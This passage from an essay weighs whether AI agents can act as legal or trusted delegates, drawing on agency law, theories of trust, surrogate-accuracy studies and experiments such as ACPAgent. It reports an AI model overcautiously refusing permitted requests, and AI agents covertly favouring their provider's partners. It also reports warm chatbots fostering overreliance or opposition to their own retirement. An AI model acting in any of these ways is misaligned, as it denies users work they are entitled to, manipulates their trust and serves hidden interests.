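Kolt is more pessimistic about controlling AI agents with the usual methods of rewards, monitoring and penalties, because the software can act very quickly and for reasons people cannot interpret. He proposes making AI agents more visible to outsiders, dividing liability among the people who build and use them, and requiring the agents to be loyal to society's wider interests as well as to the user. Desai and Riedl object that these ideas are too general for an engineer to build into a product. Their objection is reasonable for visibility and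 loyalty, but a court can decide who should pay for a loss without a technical specification.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, concludes that only the company providing the service could plausibly be the legal agent. If an author hired a literary agency that used AI to pitch her book to publishers, the agency would represent her and be responsible for what its software did. But the paper expresses doubt that the software could be properly loyal, because the companies that train, host and adapt it all impose rules that may override the user's instructions.

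Some of those rules seem compatible with loyalty. A lawyer who refuses to forge a document for a client has not betrayed him, and neither has a provider whose software will not help with fraud. A rule that secretly favors a seller seems incompatible with loyalty. *AI Agents are not ready* raises a harder problem. The user has no direct contract with most of the companies involved and cannot see or change many of the controls they set. If the provider were responsible for all of those controls, she would at least know whom to sue.

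Scholars also disagree about whether courts can impose such duties on companies without a new statute. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that the common law is unlikely to impose them, because agency requires the principal to exercise direct control. It calls on Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, starting with fields such as health care and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users toward partners at the users' expense, limit how they use data, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. Senator Mark Warner has circulated a draft bill that would prohibit AI agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

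Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts can already find that a company owes its users fiduciary duties if it markets its software as an adviser or agent and encourages them to depend on it. Those duties would cover only what the software undertook to do. Marks does not think companies should be able to disclaim them in standard terms of service.

The point about control does not refute Marks, because agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. A trustee owes duties of loyalty without taking orders from the beneficiary. But Genasci Smith and colleagues make another point that applies even if Marks is right about the law. A user often cannot see that an AI agent has favored its provider's partner, and the loss, such as $50 on a phonograph, may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

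Greenwood avoids the dispute by having providers promise particular kinds of loyal conduct in a contract. He tested this by giving an older model, GPT-4o mini, a written statement of its duties. An AI judge passed the model's response in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. In some of the failures, the model was overcautious about exceeding its authority and refused requests that were within it. The scenarios were few and specially chosen, so the result mainly shows that such promises can be tested. Providers also still decide whether to make them.

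### The capacity a user needs

This debate is mostly about what providers owe their users, and rarely addresses whether a user was capable of agreeing in the first place. The lower standard for appointing a proxy probably would not apply even if the law recognized AI agents as legal agents.

DeMott explains that under the Restatement, a person has capacity to act as a principal if she would have capacity to do the same thing herself at the time her legal agent acts. A child cannot get around the rules on children's contracts by having an adult sign for him. If this rule applied to AI agents, a user would need capacity to make each purchase at the time the software made it.

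The common law also ended a legal agent's authority automatically when the principal lost capacity. Desai and Riedl cite a Restatement comment that helps explain why: the principal's right of control presupposes that she can still assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship. Every US jurisdiction now has a statute that allows a durable power of attorney to survive the principal's incapacity.

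The lower standard therefore comes from the special law on proxies and powers of attorney. Miss K could validly sign a power over property she could not manage herself, but she used a statutory form with statutory protections. A user who clicks "I agree" on a provider's terms does not create such a power.

For now, the relevant test is the one for making a contract. To authorize an AI agent with access to her bank account, she would probably need to understand that the software can spend her money, roughly what it can buy, whether it will ask her first, and that she will have to pay. She should not have to know how the model works or to have read every clause, since hardly any user could meet that standard. She would need to understand much less to authorize an agent that only books appointments.

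#### If the user lacked capacity

A contract made without capacity can still be valid. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, a person can generally cancel a contract if a mental illness or defect prevented her from reasonably understanding its nature and consequences. But if the terms were fair and the other side did not know about her condition, she may lose that right once the contract has been carried out and reversing it would be unjust. English courts generally enforce the contract unless the other side knew, or should have known, that she lacked capacity.

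These rules protect a business that deals honestly with someone who seems capable. They will usually protect a provider that signs up users online, because it never meets them. By contrast, the man with a learning disability never had a valid lasting power of attorney, although his relatives had done nothing wrong. Someone who lacks capacity may therefore find it easier to undo the appointment of a relative than a contract with a technology company.

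However, providers may find it harder to defend a claim that they did not know a user lacked capacity. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an AI agent with access to many parts of a person's life could infer that she is in cognitive decline. Their concern is privacy, but the inference could also matter to the contract. If the software has detected that a user keeps ordering the same medicine and forgetting her appointments, a court might ask whether the provider should have known that she did not understand what she had agreed to. The answer is hard to predict, and a rule that treated providers as knowing whatever their software could infer might encourage them to monitor users more closely.

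Canceling the contract with the provider would not necessarily cancel the purchases. Each purchase is normally a separate contract with a seller, who may have had even less reason than the provider to suspect a problem. UNCITRAL's model law would attribute the purchases to the user but leave the legal consequences to other law, including any rules on incapacity. Even if she could cancel an order, she might still have to pay a reasonable price for necessities such as food.

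A user may also lose capacity after signing up. Suppose a woman authorizes an AI agent to buy her groceries in March and by November can no longer understand what it does. If it were her legal agent, its authority would end under the old common-law rule unless a statute preserved it. If it is only a tool, it has no authority to end, and it may keep ordering until somebody stops it or her card expires. A court could regard the November orders as carrying out a decision she made in March, or as new contracts she was no longer able to make.

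#### When the two standards disagree

Ms. A might pass the test for appointing a proxy and fail the one for contracting with a provider. She probably knows enough about her daughter to satisfy the 2023 Act. But if she cannot keep in mind that an app will spend her money without her approval, she probably cannot make a valid contract to let it do so, however simple the sign-up page is.

The opposite could happen to the man with a brain injury who follows explanations well but mistakes friendly visitors for old friends. He could understand and accept the terms on which an AI agent will use his bank account without having to recognize anybody. But he would fail the 2023 Act's test if he tried to appoint one of those visitors as his proxy, because he would be wrong about who the visitor was.

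The two tests could give different results even in California and Tennessee, which use a contract standard for both. To appoint her daughter there, Ms. A would have to understand an arrangement in which her daughter makes decisions for her, but to authorize an AI agent, she would have to understand an arrangement with a company she may never have heard of.

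## Whether an AI agent can be chosen as a trusted person is chosen

Suppose a retired man has talked to the same AI agent nearly every evening for two years. He has told it about his late wife, his savings and his quarrel with his brother, and its replies have never been curt. Now he wants it to pay his bills and choose his insurance. He understands that it will spend his money without asking him each time. When his sister asks why he would allow this, he says he trusts it.

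If he said this about a daughter, it would help show that he could appoint her. Navin and colleagues think that choosing a proxy depends mainly on identification, relationship, affect and trust. Moye and colleagues look for someone who has a social relationship with the principal, knows his values and is willing to serve, and Ontario's test considers genuine concern. These tests all assume that the candidate is a person. The first difficulty in applying them to an AI agent is that it is hard to say what the man has chosen.

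### The same name on a different model

The 2023 Act requires a principal to recognize the person she is appointing. Ms. A can do this by pointing at her daughter. The man can point at a name on a screen, but the agent he talks to also depends on a model, the provider's instructions to that model, a record of what he has told it, and the provider's policies on what it may do. The provider can change any of these without changing the name.

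In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts written over nine days under the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work and similar tasks. Some users had given it a name. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. This user evidently identified Rui with the model rather than with ChatGPT.

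OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that supporters were still campaigning for it eight months later.

Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they cannot show how many users felt this way, but similar reactions appear elsewhere. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a larger study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. These were the arrival of GPT-5 and a February 2023 update to the companion app Replika that stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay.

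The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users and from 13% to 38% among Replika users. People in both groups felt that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Replika's owner had changed its policy on what the chatbots would do after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. A new policy can apparently be enough to make users feel that a familiar companion has been replaced.

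Users disagree about what must be preserved for a companion to remain the same one. On July 15, 2026, at least two Chinese platforms removed the humanlike companions that their users had created. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer") (姜, 2026) describes users who exported over a million characters of conversation and loaded them into programs on their own computers. Others thought that a copy with all the old memories would still be a different companion, and said goodbye. One graduate student could not transfer any of her conversations because another user had created the companion she talked to.

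The disagreement would affect how long an appointment lasts. If the man has chosen the product, his authorization survives every update, including one that removes everything he liked about it. If he has chosen the model, the authorization should lapse when the provider replaces the model, and his bills would go unpaid until he chose again. Treating the product as his choice is more practical, but it means he is in effect choosing a company when most of what he knows is how one of its models talks.

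Ms. A's daughter could also change, if she had a stroke or married someone who turned her against her mother. But nobody can deliberately change her overnight, and the family would probably notice if she began to behave like someone else.

The #Keep4o users also noticed the change almost at once, partly because the new model had a different manner. An AI agent might begin to prefer different sellers, or change when it asks for approval, while its manner stayed the same. The man's familiarity with it would then not help him notice the change.

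A provider could let users appoint a fixed version of a model. OpenAI already gives software developers access to dated versions, but 量子位 reports that it scheduled the earliest GPT-4o, dated May 13, 2024, for withdrawal on October 23, 2026. One campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the trained model, without the data or methods behind it, so that people could run it without the company. The few users able to do so would know that they still had the delegate they appointed, but no provider would be responsible for repairing it.

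### Two years of conversation

The 2023 Act also requires the principal to understand the general nature of the relationship with the proxy. The man is a customer of the provider. His relationship with the AI agent is harder to classify, but calling it a friendship would not be unusual. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), only 11.8% of the chatbot users surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using one, but 45.8% described something like a friendship or a family bond.

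Moye and colleagues want the relationship to be social rather than professional, but the two are difficult to separate with an AI agent. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 heavy users. People confided in ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells mainly as an assistant, and used Replika, a companion app, to help them write. An AI agent that pays the man's bills and listens to him grieve has both a professional and a social relationship with him. If he pays a subscription, the provider partly resembles the paid carers whom Ontario bars from serving as proxies unless they are family.

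The length of the relationship is also less informative than it would be with a person. Ms. A's daughter has had decades of chances to let her mother down, while the AI agent has had few in its two years of evening conversations with the man. It has not held his money or had to choose, in any way he could see, between his interests and someone else's.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly chose whether the model could draw on a participant's earlier conversations. Access to those conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Four weeks may be too short for a shared past to matter, but the result is a reason to doubt that a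 stored record turns long use into a relationship the way a shared history does.

### Trusting and relying

When the man says he trusts the AI agent, he may mean only that it works. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier drew the standard distinction between trust and reliance. She held that to trust someone is to rely on that person's good will toward you. Immanuel Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. A customer can rely on a shopkeeper's fear of losing business, but she trusts him only if she also counts on him not to want her harmed.

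Baier adds that people who trust usually leave the other person some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. A proxy is also trusted with limited discretion. Ms. A cannot specify everything her daughter should do, so she depends on her daughter's good will for the rest. The man also leaves the AI agent discretion when he lets it choose his insurance, but it is much less clear that the agent has any good will for him to depend on.

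Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, held that trust requires a commitment from the person trusted, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. She thought good will was irrelevant. If a colleague always brings too much lunch, you may come to rely on a spare sandwich, but he doesn't betray you if he eats it himself one day, because he never committed to feeding you.

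Hawley's account of trust fits professional delegates better than Baier's does. The trust company in JG's case had duties to him, so he could trust it even if nobody there was fond of him. An AI agent can produce the words "I'll always look after you", but it is unclear who is making that commitment. No court could enforce it against the software, and the providers in Greenwood's survey accepted no fiduciary duties.

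### The dispute over trustworthy software

Many philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI but not trust it. Ryan (*In AI We Trust*, 2020) argues that AI has no emotions and that nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, citing Baier and Russell Hardin. For Hardin, trusting someone means believing that your interests are part of theirs.

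Pepijn Al gives a more practical reason in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. Al writes that a friend who knows you are counting on her has an extra reason to keep your secret, but counting on your car does not make it less likely to break down, and trusting YouTube's algorithm does not improve its recommendations. Blaming the car or the algorithm achieves nothing either.

These examples apply less well to an AI agent built on a language model. The man can type "I'm counting on you", and the software may then produce more careful work. But this change is not evidence that his dependence matters to the software, and the effect might disappear with the next model.

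Other philosophers define trustworthiness in a way that software can satisfy. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, base it on obligations that come from a thing's function. A heart ought to pump blood because that is its function. An AI system likewise ought to perform its function in the way its makers intended, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it tends to do so. Philip Nickel's view, summarized in *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, also does not require good will. He holds that trusting medical AI means giving it discretionary authority. By that definition, the man trusts his AI agent when he lets it choose his insurance, whether or not that is wise.

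Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend their account partly by appeal to ordinary speech. People say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbor's old one, and a theory that rules this out has to explain why they are mistaken. Kelp and Simion also warn that patients may suffer if they refuse to trust software that diagnoses some cancers better than doctors do. They are not convinced that software is incapable of betrayal. If betraying someone means failing to do what you ought to do, and not merely what the person predicted, then a system with a function can betray someone.

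Rune Nyrup objects in *Trustworthy AI: a plea for modest anthropocentrism* (2023) that a system's function may be bad for the person using it. Another critic, J. Adam Carter, gives the example of YouTube's recommender, which could be excellent at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that such a recommender would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching.

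The reply seems right, but it means the man would need to know a lot about his AI agent. If the provider designed it partly to earn commissions from insurers, the agent could be entirely trustworthy in serving a purpose he did not know about. Ms. A does not have this problem, because nobody designed her daughter for a purpose that Ms. A might have misunderstood.

Whether people trust software is a separate question from whether it deserves trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They note that a system can seem trustworthy without being so, or be trustworthy without seeming so, and they distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, including its sincerity. The man could be right that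 the AI agent performs well but wrong to infer that it would take his side against its provider, as a daughter might.

### Trusting the company

Al advises trusting the developers, who can respond to trust and take the blame. Fei Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) also attributes trustworthiness to a network that includes people. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well.

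The reaction to the loss of GPT-4o fits Al's view fairly well. Users mourned the model but blamed OpenAI. One wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, "This feels cruel, Sam." In Lai's sample, 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." By Baier's standard, people who feel betrayed and not just disappointed had trusted someone, who here seems to have been OpenAI or the people running it.

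Hawley doubted that anyone can trust a group. She thought that much of the anger people direct at organizations is really anger at individual members or at society. The message to Altman gives her view some support. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts part of her argument but thinks that trust does not require such anger. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts without trusting them. Trusting a court or a company involves judging favorably its commitments and its ability to act on them.

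This is probably the best way to make sense of the man's trust. A company can keep a commitment when it replaces a model and pay compensation if it breaks one, but he then needs evidence about the company. OpenAI had publicized GPT-5 in advance, yet one creative professional complained of losing GPT-4o without notice and called it "a huge blow to business". OpenAI brought the model back within days. It may have done so because it responds to people who depend on it, or only because it was afraid of losing subscribers. Baier would count that fear as grounds for relying on the company but not for trusting it. Two years of kind conversation would not help the man tell which explanation is right.

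### Concern, values and willingness

It would be strange to ask the man Ontario's question about genuine concern when the question is about his AI agent. If philosophers cannot agree on whether software could have the right kind of concern, an examiner has no agreed answer to use in judging the man's answer.

Perhaps it is enough that the software behaves as if it cared. Cheng Yu, a user in 姜's report, runs a hotpot restaurant, and her hands are cracked from the work. Her AI companion, Ai Rui, used to tell her to take better care of herself and list four or five steps for treating her hands. The advice was presumably just as good whether or not Ai Rui felt anything, and feeling matters even less for a task like paying an electricity bill on time.

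A daughter's concern matters because it helps predict what she will do when she has no instructions, when helping is inconvenient and when nobody is watching. Stable caring behavior in software could help predict the same things. But that behavior comes from training and instructions that the provider could change for commercial reasons, or because a regulator required it, even if nothing had gone wrong between the man and his AI agent.

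Users do not necessarily misunderstand this. Manoli and colleagues found people who were deeply attached to chatbots and still denied that they had "real" human qualities. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) similarly describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed but attribute intentions to it anyway. So it would be unfair to treat the man as deluded because he says that his AI agent cares about him. As with the patient who chooses her neighbor because of a delusion, it is better to ask whether he would make the same choice without the belief. He might, if he mainly wants something to stop him from missing payments.

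An AI agent may do better on knowing the principal's values. Participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues were fairly comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the model (an average score of 68.2 out of 100). The man may have told his AI agent things he has never told his sister, and relatives often do not know what a patient would want. But this knowledge can also be used against him. A daughter who knows he cannot resist a bargain can protect him from one, while software designed to sell could exploit the same weakness.

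A person's willingness to serve is informative because she could refuse. A daughter who agrees to be a proxy is giving up evenings and accepting some painful decisions, which suggests that she takes the role seriously. An AI agent gives up no free time to serve. According to Manoli and colleagues, its constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance are part of what attracts users, but these traits do not show that it has accepted anything. The provider, rather than the agent, can refuse. For example, Cheng Yu sent the AI companion Ai Rui a message about dinner and received a notice that the companion no longer existed.

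### Affection as evidence

Affection for a proxy is useful evidence when it comes from how the proxy has behaved. Ms. A probably loves her daughter partly because her daughter has done her small kindnesses for decades, some of them inconvenient to do. The man's affection for his AI agent would be a much poorer guide if it came from something unrelated to how well the agent would serve him.

The British experiment tested one such influence. Kirk and colleagues used a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, funnier and more inclined to talk about feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They randomly assigned participants to one of five strengths of the pattern, so differences in attachment between the groups should not reflect differences between the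 participants themselves.

| Participants' ratings over four weeks | Warmer versions compared with colder ones, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relied on the model or its advice | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 |

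People became more attached to the warmer versions of the model and relied on them slightly more, but did not find them more helpful. In the later lecture *Trust*, Baier describes trust as part feeling and part belief in the other's good will and competence. The researchers could change the feeling by adjusting a number, with little change in how useful participants found the model.

Participants also remained attached even as some of their enjoyment faded. They initially rated the warmer versions 11 points higher for engagement, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The man could therefore find his AI agent harder to give up even as he enjoyed it less.

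These effects are modest, and the most attractive versions were only moderately warm. The participants talked to the model but did not give it any money to spend, so the study cannot show that affection would lead them to authorize more. Still, models on sale show some of the same warmth. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat warmer than the unmodified Llama model, and their warmth scores for 100 models rose steadily from 2023 to 2025.

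Chatbots can also express affection when a person is especially likely to be moved by it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes participants who became dependent after they disclosed their problems and a chatbot responded with support. One chatbot, Alaric, tended to respond to a participant with support and care, which may have made the participant rely more on their romantic relationship with it. A friend might respond the same way, but her other behavior would help show whether she meant it, while Alaric had little to offer except more conversation.

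Human proxies also win affection they don't deserve, such as the nephew who steals from his uncle. The charming hospital visitor might win as much affection in four weeks as Kirk's warmest model. None of these studies compares how well affection for chatbots and affection for people predict good behavior. It would therefore be inconsistent to let people appoint charming relatives but reject an AI agent simply because it is charming.

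But the comparison is closest for people the principal has not known for long. Pretending to care about someone for thirty years is hard work, so most people who seem to care for that long probably do. Software can produce caring words indefinitely without effort, whatever its provider built it to do. The nephew also has to win over each victim himself, but a provider can adjust an AI agent's manner for all its users at once and see which version keeps them subscribed.

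Baier thinks a trust relationship is morally sound only if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on, a test that separates some of these cases. If Ms. A's daughter learned that her mother was counting on her love, she would probably love her no less. The uncle's trust would be less likely to survive if he learned that his nephew was counting on him not to look at his bank statements. A provider would fail the test in the same way if it relied on the man's fondness to stop him from checking his insurance premiums, but not if it relied on his being satisfied with them.

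Affection can also make a delegate harder to dismiss. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. The case for a low standard depends partly on the principal being able to end the appointment easily, but the man might keep an AI agent that overpays for his insurance because he could not bear to lose it. For some people the loss would be serious. Among the Reddit posts about losing an attachment, around 20% of those by Replika users and 15% of those by ChatGPT users also mentioned mental health, though the researchers counted words and did not diagnose anyone. De Freitas does not think attachment to AI is a problem in itself, and says it can give people a sense of security.

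The warmer versions affected a cross-section of adults in the British experiment, so these effects are not limited to people with dementia. If the man's memory were failing, it would be unfair to reject his affection as a reason while accepting the same reason from his sister. But the argument for equal treatment could instead support giving little weight to either person's affection when an AI agent is about to get access to a bank account.

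## Judging a delegate whose reasoning cannot be inspected

Ms. A cannot inspect her daughter's reasoning. If she asks how her daughter would decide about a ventilator, she may get a comforting answer instead of a true one. There is also no accepted test of whether her daughter is competent to decide for her. In *Competency to Decide for Another*, the law professor Elyn Saks reports searching six databases and finding nothing on how well a proxy must understand a decision to make it for someone else. If Ms. A can still appoint her daughter, it may seem unfair to object that the retired man cannot check his AI agent's reasoning.

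People who call AI agents opaque, though, may mean that the user cannot inspect an agent's reasoning, that even experts cannot, or that its good conduct so far is a poor guide to what it will do in a new situation. No expert can read the daughter's mind either, so the comparison between her and the agent depends mostly on how well each one's past conduct predicts the next decision.

### How often relatives get it wrong

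Human proxies are often wrong about what patients want, which helps the case for AI agents. A 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke. Their surrogates, the people chosen by the patient or by law to decide for them, separately predicted their answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios.

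*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned life-saving or life-sustaining treatment, so the 68% figure may not apply to a decision like Ms. A's hip operation. It also measures agreement with what patients said while well enough to answer, since nobody can find out what an unconscious patient would choose.

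The review found no significant difference in accuracy between surrogates whom patients had chosen and relatives whom the law would assign. This weakens the argument for the lower standard that patients know who understands them best. The finding matters less if patients mainly want someone they trust, and many of the older people in Kim's Michigan survey were content to let a relative depart from their wishes to some extent.

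The evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The 2006 review found no significant improvement from earlier discussions. *I Wish I Knew* describes similar results from later research on couples, and adds that discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates drew on earlier conversations for confidence that they were deciding correctly. These findings suggest that some conversations make surrogates surer without making them more accurate.

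*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 patient-surrogate pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in surrogates' accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Both studies are small, but listening to a patient explain her values may be more useful than a quick conversation about ventilators. Across the studies in that review, the median rate of agreement between patients and surrogates was 71%, and rates ranged from 33% to 100%.

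Even these percentages can overstate surrogates' accuracy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports 76.5% agreement overall among 200 patient-surrogate pairs asked about hypothetical strokes. Agreement reached 96% when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everybody would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates correctly identified only one of the five patients who did not want it. Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios, so in the worst one the surrogates did no better than chance.

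Some of the errors may come from surrogates answering a question other than what the patient would choose. Surrogates become more accurate when researchers specifically tell them to predict this. In one study of mostly white, educated American women, 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on her or his preferences. The mixed-methods study also found that surrogates can differ from their partners in how much risk they accept, and can't entirely set their own wishes aside. A daughter who knows that her mother would refuse an operation may agree to it anyway because she cannot bear the alternative.

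### What Ms. A relies on instead

If relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time, accuracy cannot be the whole reason for relying on them. Ms. A also has grounds for trusting her daughter because she has watched her handle money, illness and bad news. None of this tested how her daughter would decide about surgery, but how a person behaves in one part of life usually gives some idea of how she will behave in another.

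They also share a way of life. The daughter has been in pain, has visited people in hospital, and knows roughly what her mother means by not wanting to be a burden. Ms. A can use her own reactions to guess her daughter's. The ventilator would frighten Ms. A, so she can guess that it will frighten her daughter, and she can warn the doctor about that.

When the daughter decides, she can explain her reasons to the surgeon and the rest of the family, who have enough experience to recognize some bad excuses. If she keeps returning to the cost of care, a cousin may wonder whether the inheritance is influencing her. A court can also enforce her duties, which gives her a reason to decide carefully even when she is tired.

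All of these checks can fail. The nephew who empties his uncle's bank account has a long history with him and probably a good explanation for each withdrawal. But the checks fail in different ways, so a family that notices nothing wrong in the nephew's manner may still find the problem in the bank statements.

The retired man's history with his AI agent is mostly conversation. The agent has never been in pain, although it has learned from what people have written about pain. It can explain any choice at length, but the explanation may not match how it made the choice. Its provider has usually accepted little liability.

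An AI agent is much easier to test repeatedly than a human proxy. The man could ask it to choose between the same insurance policies fifty times, changing one fact each time, and see whether its choice depended on the price, the coverage or the name of the insurer. Ms. A could not test her daughter this way on the ventilator decision, because the repetition would upset her daughter, who would also remember her earlier answers. Few users will run such tests, and a person who needs help with his bills may be the least able to design them.

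### An AI proxy for resuscitation decisions

The closest thing to a trial of an AI proxy is a small study from Singapore, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026). Sim, Foong and colleagues built ACPAgent, a prototype using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ran four workshops in which 15 people trained it to make resuscitation decisions for them. The participants were all at least 40, mostly well educated, and had personal or family experience of serious illness. Six could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy.

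Each participant first told ACPAgent which daily activities mattered most, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives in dispute. In each one, the participant said whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. After they answered, ACPAgent showed its recommendation and reasons, and the participant said whether they agreed. For the "training", the software added the participant's preferences and latest feedback to the instructions for the next round, without altering the model.

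Participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%. They read a reasoned recommendation before saying whether it suited them, and in nine of the 65 cases they accepted a recommendation that was the opposite of what they had just chosen. The 68% for surrogates is how often they correctly predicted an answer they had not seen, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The figure is lower when ACPAgent's recommendations are compared with the participants' own first choices. It is also lower for a crude rule that ignores the participants' values and recommends CPR only in the first two of the five scenarios, where the outlook was better.

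| What is compared | Matches out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Participant's verdict after reading ACPAgent's reasons | 65 (86.7%) |
| Participant's own earlier choice and ACPAgent's recommendation | 56 (74.7%) |
| Participant's own earlier choice and the crude rule | 53 (70.7%) |

The crude rule was chosen with hindsight, but someone could plausibly have guessed it beforehand. As with the clot-dissolving drug, most of ACPAgent's apparent skill could come from knowing what people usually want in that situation. ACPAgent still did slightly better than the rule, but with 15 people, the three-case difference could easily be luck.

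ACPAgent's 74.7% can't be fairly compared with the 68% for relatives. Participants had told ACPAgent their goals and limits within the hour, whereas a daughter may be relying on a remark her mother made years ago. The scenarios were also simpler than real illness, and Sim and colleagues think they may have steered people's answers. A fair comparison would give a relative and an AI agent the same information about the same patient and have both predict answers that neither had seen.

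The nine reversals are the most interesting result for delegation. In each of the last three rounds, one participant, who had never heard of advance care planning, first disagreed with ACPAgent's recommendation and then accepted it. The explanations may have helped him see what he really valued. Another participant said the software gave her words for feelings she had not known how to express. But a fluent explanation might also have talked him out of a good choice. If he later lost capacity, his doctors would have a record of his approval but no way to tell whether he had been helped or misled.

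Two other participants had the opposite complaint, that ACPAgent was too agreeable, and one wanted it to challenge him more. ACPAgent had matched both men's choices in all five rounds, a perfect score on the usual measure of accuracy. That would please someone who wants a proxy to repeat his instructions, but not someone who wants a second opinion.

The participants disagreed about how much authority to give the software. One said she would prefer it to a doctor or her relatives. She expected a doctor to perform CPR whatever she wanted, and thought her relatives might want her to live no matter what. Another agreed with four of its five recommendations but still thought that decisions about life support were too painful to leave to it. He also said that his trust would depend on who owned it. A woman who trusted it because she had trained it still wanted another person to witness the process,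 and said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it.

Other researchers have proposed that software should advise human surrogates instead of replacing them. One such tool is a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that estimates what a particular patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than her predicted wishes. Surrogates generally wanted to keep control of how the prediction was used, and some worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care or that it might be biased against minority groups.

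Most work on AI in advance care planning is advisory in this way. Sim and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found software that extracts preferences from medical records, predicts when a patient should start planning, or helps people reflect on their values. With any of these, the daughter still decides, and she can ignore a prediction that does not sound like her mother.

### Whether users notice a worse delegate

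Ms. A's trust in her daughter is good evidence partly because she would have noticed if her daughter had let her down. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI agent does a poor job for them. In the experiment, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes. The agents then haggled with one another without consulting anybody, and in the version that counted they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

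The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know about the difference.

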